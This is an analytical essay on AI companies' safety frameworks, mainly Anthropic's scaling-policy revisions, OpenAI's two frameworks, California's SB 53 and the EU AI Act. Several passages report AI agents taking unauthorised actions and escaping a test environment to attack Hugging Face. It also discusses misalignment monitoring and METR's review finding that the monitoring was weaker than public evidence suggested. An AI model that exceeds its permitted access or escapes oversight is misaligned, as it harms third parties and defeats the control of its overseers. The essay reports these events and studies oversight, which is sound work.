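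The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required better protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models they would apply to.

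In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a more capable model but could not yet protect it to the required level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the overhaul, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

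The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025, the company decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unlikely to help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The main ones were classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers, and running them took cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

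### What held the promise in place

Nobody outside Anthropic could force it to pause training. If the company had secretly broken its policy, it might have faced a deception claim, but it had reserved the right to revise the policy and could largely avoid that risk by doing so openly.

The promise depended instead on people who believed in it, and on Anthropic's reputation among them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, easier hiring makes up for part of the burden of a safety promise, and breaking the promise should hurt the company because the people it attracted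 may leave.

Anthropic also appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy and allowed staff to report breaches anonymously. It also had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created to help choose its directors and keep the company to its public mission. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust can object to a weaker policy but can't veto it under these rules.

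### How the exception for rivals grew

The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon unless somebody intervened.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception from covering a rogue developer to covering something closer to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add only a little to an existing danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

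Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. Version 2.0 replaced comprehensive testing every three months with testing every six months or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic activated it, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each change, and some may have been improvements, but each one reduced what the company had to do before moving on to a more capable model.

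### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The company's dispute with the Pentagon that week over military uses of its models is unlikely to have caused the change. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry.

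| Part of the old policy | Position in February 2026 | Treatment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Running since May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Internal oversight, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer | In place | Kept |
| Security against theft by state-backed attackers | Not yet achieved | Became a recommendation to the industry |
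| A case that risks are acceptable for a model able to do a junior AI researcher's job | Due once a model reached that level | Dropped, with a similar recommendation to the industry at a higher threshold |
| A pause if safeguards fall behind | Never triggered | Dropped as a general promise |

Anthropic still promises to delay development of "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

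Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The company added two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Trust must approve the report. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists goals for security and other safety work, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and it later reports whether it met them.

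### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the overhaul, one of which was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few people.

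Another reason Anthropic gave was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The last was that a single company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

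Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the collective action argument behind these reasons. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. A promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe.

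In the model used earlier, leaders drop a promise when what they must give up to keep it, C, exceeds the most they are willing to give up, L. Competition usually raises C. The collective action argument lowers L, because leaders who accept it no longer think a unilateral pause does much good, and may think it does harm. The wish to prevent a catastrophe led Anthropic to make the promise, and could also lead it to break it. A conviction about outcomes is therefore a less secure basis for a commitment than a conviction that one should keep one's word.

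But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose four companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the chance falls from 4% to 3% at best, and it may not fall at all if the others take its customers and staff. If all four reason this way, none stops and the risk stays at 4%. The argument is also convenient for a company whose leaders and investors expect to make a lot of money by continuing, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much of the decision was about safety.

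The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and the rest race ahead, had "not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was by then arguably in the lead, and a leader has more room to slow down than a company that is behind.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted such policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to produce more agreement about the risks. He regrets that Anthropic's first version gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

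Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy is that it called for something Anthropic could not do in time. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic could secure its models against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected that if Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and the rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

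He also thought that the policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would face requirements it could not meet, so they had a reason to conclude that it had not. Legal liability can create the same problem by making companies reluctant to record what they find. A voluntary promise may be no better than a legal duty at encouraging honest assessments if the consequences of those assessments are severe enough.

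Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, but he objects to promising one in advance. He doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions, because they would depend on politics and on what evidence others found convincing. That is a reasonable objection to a rigid rule. But a promise is mainly useful when the company would otherwise be tempted to continue training, and a company that decides case by case will face that temptation each time.

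### Why the existing safeguards survived

Most of the parts that Anthropic kept were ones it had already built and could afford. It had mostly developed its classifiers, so it only had to keep running and improving them, and it said that the ASL-3 safeguards came at "reasonable costs". Some rivals had adopted similar classifiers, so Anthropic stood to lose less business by keeping its own. It had not yet built security against state-backed thieves. Doing so would have been extremely expensive and would have slowed Anthropic down while its rivals carried on.

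These differences were all present at once, so the case cannot show which mattered most. Anthropic also had better evidence for the existing safeguards than for ones nobody had designed, and it has not yet had to maintain the existing ones through a steep rise in cost. It is encouraging that Anthropic has kept them, but the evidence that they will last would be stronger if it had done so while a competitor abandoned its classifiers and started to win Anthropic's customers.

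The pledge to pause never faced that test either, because Anthropic dropped it before having to act on it. A company gives up little when it makes a promise about a distant situation, and it gains recruits and goodwill immediately. As the situation approaches, the sacrifice becomes real, but the company has already received much of the benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, said he could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies abandon demanding safety promises when the time comes to keep them. On this evidence, a company that wants a safeguard to last would do better to build it early than to promise it for later.

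### What people had believed

Many people outside Anthropic thought the promise was firm, partly because its staff had told them so. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy properly. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only meant that the text drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

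Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much had changed. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said, "I don’t think we’re making any kind of U-turn." Thomas accepted that the first version and many statements by staff, including his own, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, though he thought version 3.0 was a better policy.

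The misunderstanding mattered because people acted on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some role in recruitment. He said the aim on regulation had been to show that if-then rules worked so that legislators could adopt them.

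Both could be partly right. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic covers those duties in a separate compliance document. But none of those duties stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

Hardly any of the critics thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, given its goals, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a model that the old policy would have blocked, but he concluded that its remaining "commitments" were only statements of intent.

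Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A pause threshold would have provided such a moment, even if Anthropic had set it badly.

Williams and Freund had mixed views on Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge. They were rather negative at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they feared that other developers would weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency, and noted that Anthropic was still largely "grading its own homework". They also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did and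 that would have placed little burden on it, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level.

### Later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic might pause even when none of its specific promises required a pause. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Both changes strengthened the policy slightly. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

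Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, made a more important change to the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold defines the "highly capable" models to which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, it must get one only if the Trust requests it.

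Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Anthropic gives the example of a field whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, through threefold gains in each of hardware and efficiency. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for growth of about 81 times (9 × 9).

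The doubling has to be in the overall rate of progress. If AI tools made research twice as productive but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed unless its models could also replace its whole research staff. It reasons that progress is less likely to run out of control if it isn't speeding up. That is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the company's research before the strictest parts of the policy apply.

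Version 3.4 also reduced how many employees must see the complete Risk Report, from everyone with regular security clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. The change slightly weakens the protection staff can provide, because they can't object to what they don't know about.

In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its shares began trading.

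### METR's review of the Risk Report

Outside review is the main test of whether Risk Reports can partly replace the old pledge. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. Anthropic bases this assessment on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

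METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR judged that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

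This is a good result for transparency. Anthropic gave a critical reviewer access to unflattering evidence, and readers of the public report alone would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. It is more worrying for safety, because limited capability is the one protection that Anthropic is working to remove, by building more capable models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with a more capable model. Under the new policy, a critical review has no automatic consequence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether to continue.

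Anthropic has also given METR more access than the policy requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. This access makes the staff harder to mislead than if they only received a finished document, but the arrangement is voluntary. METR also helped develop the kind of policy it is now helping to test, so it is not a complete outsider.

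The Roadmap has produced at least one early success. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal built on safeguards it already had.

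### Pauses without a pledge

Anthropic did slow down after withdrawing its promise. In mid-August 2026, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

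On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

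These delays closely resemble what Anthropic promised in 2023, and they suggest its leaders will still give something up for safety. But the August pause followed embarrassing incidents, when the company also had legal and commercial reasons to be careful. OpenAI had also slowed down that month, so Anthropic had less to lose by pausing.

The November delay looks more like conviction, although investors did not treat it as a serious loss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that weekend of a major breakthrough at the company.

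The risk to its reputation had not stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge, and the backlash continued nine months later. Nolan describes prominent safety researchers breaking with the company and more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at the protest. The backlash did not prevent the share sale, but it may have made a voluntary delay more attractive.

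Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may not be long enough to count. Anthropic's other new measure is smaller. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Until such a law passes, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

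## AI safety frameworks before and after the law required them

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because no outsider had the power to enforce it. Outsiders also had no power to enforce the promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Laws in California and the European Union now cover safety frameworks, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. Regulators can now penalise some developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives those developers a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less.

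### Promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

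*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

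The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because their text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies with no points, while their table gives it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published no adequate evidence that they protected their weights as promised. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

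A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. High scores can mislead too. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

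The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that did what it promised might have done the same without promising, just as the emissions of Responsible Care members might have fallen anyway.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most powerful models, and the accompanying Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

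| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
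| What they must produce | A public safety framework, and a public report with each new frontier model | A public safety framework | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, but it writes the framework itself. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its models internally. It sets almost no minimum standards for these practices. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

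Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, on how little the law requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly".

The California penalty is small for companies of this size. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, so the chance of having to pay depends on that office's priorities. The EU can impose much larger fines, up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. But the European Commission would have to show that the company broke the AI Act, and the company's departure from its own framework would not automatically prove that.

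Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's voluntary safety framework. The current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat.

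OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. A misaligned model might deceive its developers or otherwise work against their intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated both its own framework and SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous.

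The Midas Project's reading is more natural because the framework's list of safeguards for High cyber capability doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI relied on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in the adjacent column explaining why the capability is dangerous. But a separate table on long-range autonomy also mentions a report on misalignment safeguards, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. A regulator seeking a penalty would have to argue about a badly drafted sentence that OpenAI wrote.

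The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case might still involve SB 53.

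### OpenAI's second document

On May 28, 2026, three months after the allegation, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the EU Code.

OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. It said it keeps the two documents separate partly because the laws set their own definitions of catastrophic risk and apply to models above a computing-power threshold, whereas OpenAI wants to be able to revise its own definitions as the science improves.

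Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the promises OpenAI made when it restructured as a for-profit company, called the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no explicit promise to halt development |
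| Outside testing | If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Models used internally | Covers agents used only inside OpenAI if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that evade oversight |
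| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Less careful rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under three conditions | No such provision |

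The group is right about halting development. The legal document copies the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word and calls it Tier 3, but leaves out the instruction to halt. It says OpenAI may approve continued development of a model whose risk is acceptable, which might imply that OpenAI would stop work on other models. But a regulator would find it hard to penalise a company for breaking a commitment that is only implied.

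The complaint about outside testing is weaker. In both documents, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing, so the voluntary promise was never firm. The EU Code generally requires signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, so OpenAI may have to do more outside testing than its own document suggests. The full version of its EU framework may also include more than the public summary, but outsiders cannot check.

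OpenAI's legal document seems to follow the statute closely on internal use. SB 53 mentions internal models that circumvent oversight, and the legal document uses nearly the same words. The voluntary document covers more, and only it mentions the safeguard at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for internal use. By then, skipping those safeguards would no longer have violated the document OpenAI had designated as its SB 53 framework, because it omitted them. There is no evidence that OpenAI created this second document for that purpose, and it had an innocent reason to publish one before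 August, when EU fines became possible.

It is therefore fair to call some important clauses "watered-down", but not the whole document, which covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. The Preparedness Framework also had critics before the law existed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

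Even as a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework can have legal consequences for OpenAI. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A person injured by one of OpenAI's models could also cite the framework in a negligence suit.

### The clause about rivals

The 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the reduction, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

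OpenAI's reasoning is similar to that in Anthropic's 2024 policy, but OpenAI's exception is narrower in one way, because Anthropic's also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it requires little. Suppose four companies have strong safeguards and a fifth releases a similar model with almost none. If all four had a clause like OpenAI's, each could cut its safeguards to slightly above the fifth company's level and still be more protective than the fifth. The least careful developer would then set the standard for the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met it, and none would be responsible for the combined effect.

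OpenAI does not seem to have publicly invoked the clause. It may not need to, because under the framework the Safety Advisory Group must also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could influence that decision without any public announcement.

The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter as written because it has no exception for what competitors do. But its promise to keep risks at "acceptable levels" is probably vague enough for OpenAI to take competitors into account.

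### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary commitments before OpenAI did. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The document covers the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotaging its developers' work or escaping their control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

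Anthropic's voluntary policy is still stricter than California's SB 53 on outside testing and internal use. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, while Anthropic's policy requires outside review in certain cases. For models used internally, the law requires developers to send regular risk summaries to a state agency, but Anthropic's policy requires a public report. Neither the law nor the current policy requires Anthropic to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

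Anthropic's pledge to pause was in its voluntary safety framework, and the company dropped it two months after publishing the framework the law required. California's SB 53 probably didn't cause the removal, though it also didn't require Anthropic to keep the pledge. Anthropic's staff had been discussing the change since January 2025, eight months before the governor signed the bill, and they cited competition and feasibility as reasons.

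Google, Meta and xAI had also published voluntary frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Google argued in its framework that some safeguards do much less good unless other developers adopt them too. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level. Google and Meta had both signed the White House commitments, but Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a safety report.

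The clearest reported breach was at xAI, which published its safety policy in August 2025. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that the company's own documents show it violated the policy almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch noticed the violation, but SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it. A law that makes companies follow their own policies should do the most good at a company like this, where ethical conviction seems weak.

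### A voluntary clause under pressure

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep its promise to halt development, which it had left out of the legal document. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

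OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and it restarted that run on August 28. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

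OpenAI partly kept its framework's promise to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but it continued some training of Astra under stricter security. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of having standards ready.

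Even so, OpenAI delayed its most capable model after crossing a threshold it had set years earlier, and SB 53 did not require it to slow training. This is better evidence for a voluntary commitment than Anthropic's pledge, which Anthropic withdrew before having to act on it. But conviction may not have been the main reason. OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack had given it urgent legal and commercial reasons to improve security.

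### Does enforcement make promises narrower?

A company that writes its own rules gains little legally by promising more than the law requires, and it could be punished for breaking any extra promise it makes. Lawyers at Canadian chemical companies had the same worry about signing the Responsible Care statement. OpenAI's legal document fits this argument because it stays close to the statute on internal use and leaves out the most burdensome promise in the company's voluntary document.

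The penalties in SB 53 are too small to explain much of this. If OpenAI expected to break a particular clause by accident once every ten years and pay the full $1 million penalty each time, the clause would cost it an average of $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. Its lawyers are more likely to worry about bad publicity, EU fines, or private lawsuits in which a plaintiff could use an official finding against the company.

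So far, enforcement seems to have led developers to split their promises between voluntary and legally required documents more than to abandon them. When Astra became Critical, OpenAI's voluntary document still contained its promise to halt development. However, a company may neglect its voluntary document once it has another to show regulators. OpenAI had last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and the lack of a new version suggests that it missed its own target of reviewing the framework at least once a year.

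A narrow promise that every company has to keep is arguably worth more than a broad one that companies can drop when it becomes inconvenient. The White House commitments were broad, but nobody could tell whether many of the signatories had kept them. Under SB 53, a large developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and explain it. The law also binds every developer above its thresholds, so complying should put a company at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

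But nobody has yet shown that the narrow promise holds. Ten months after the Midas Project's allegation, California had announced no penalty, so other developers know little about how strictly it will read their frameworks. The law also barely applied to the most serious incident of the year, the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack triggered no disclosure rule, and that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

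Legislators could prevent some of the narrowing by specifying what a framework must promise. A developer can meet California's requirement on outside evaluators by describing a policy of using them when it sees fit. The EU Code is harder to satisfy in that way because it specifies when signatories must use them. But regulators who write such specific requirements have to know which precautions work, and in a field that changes this quickly, they may require the wrong ones.

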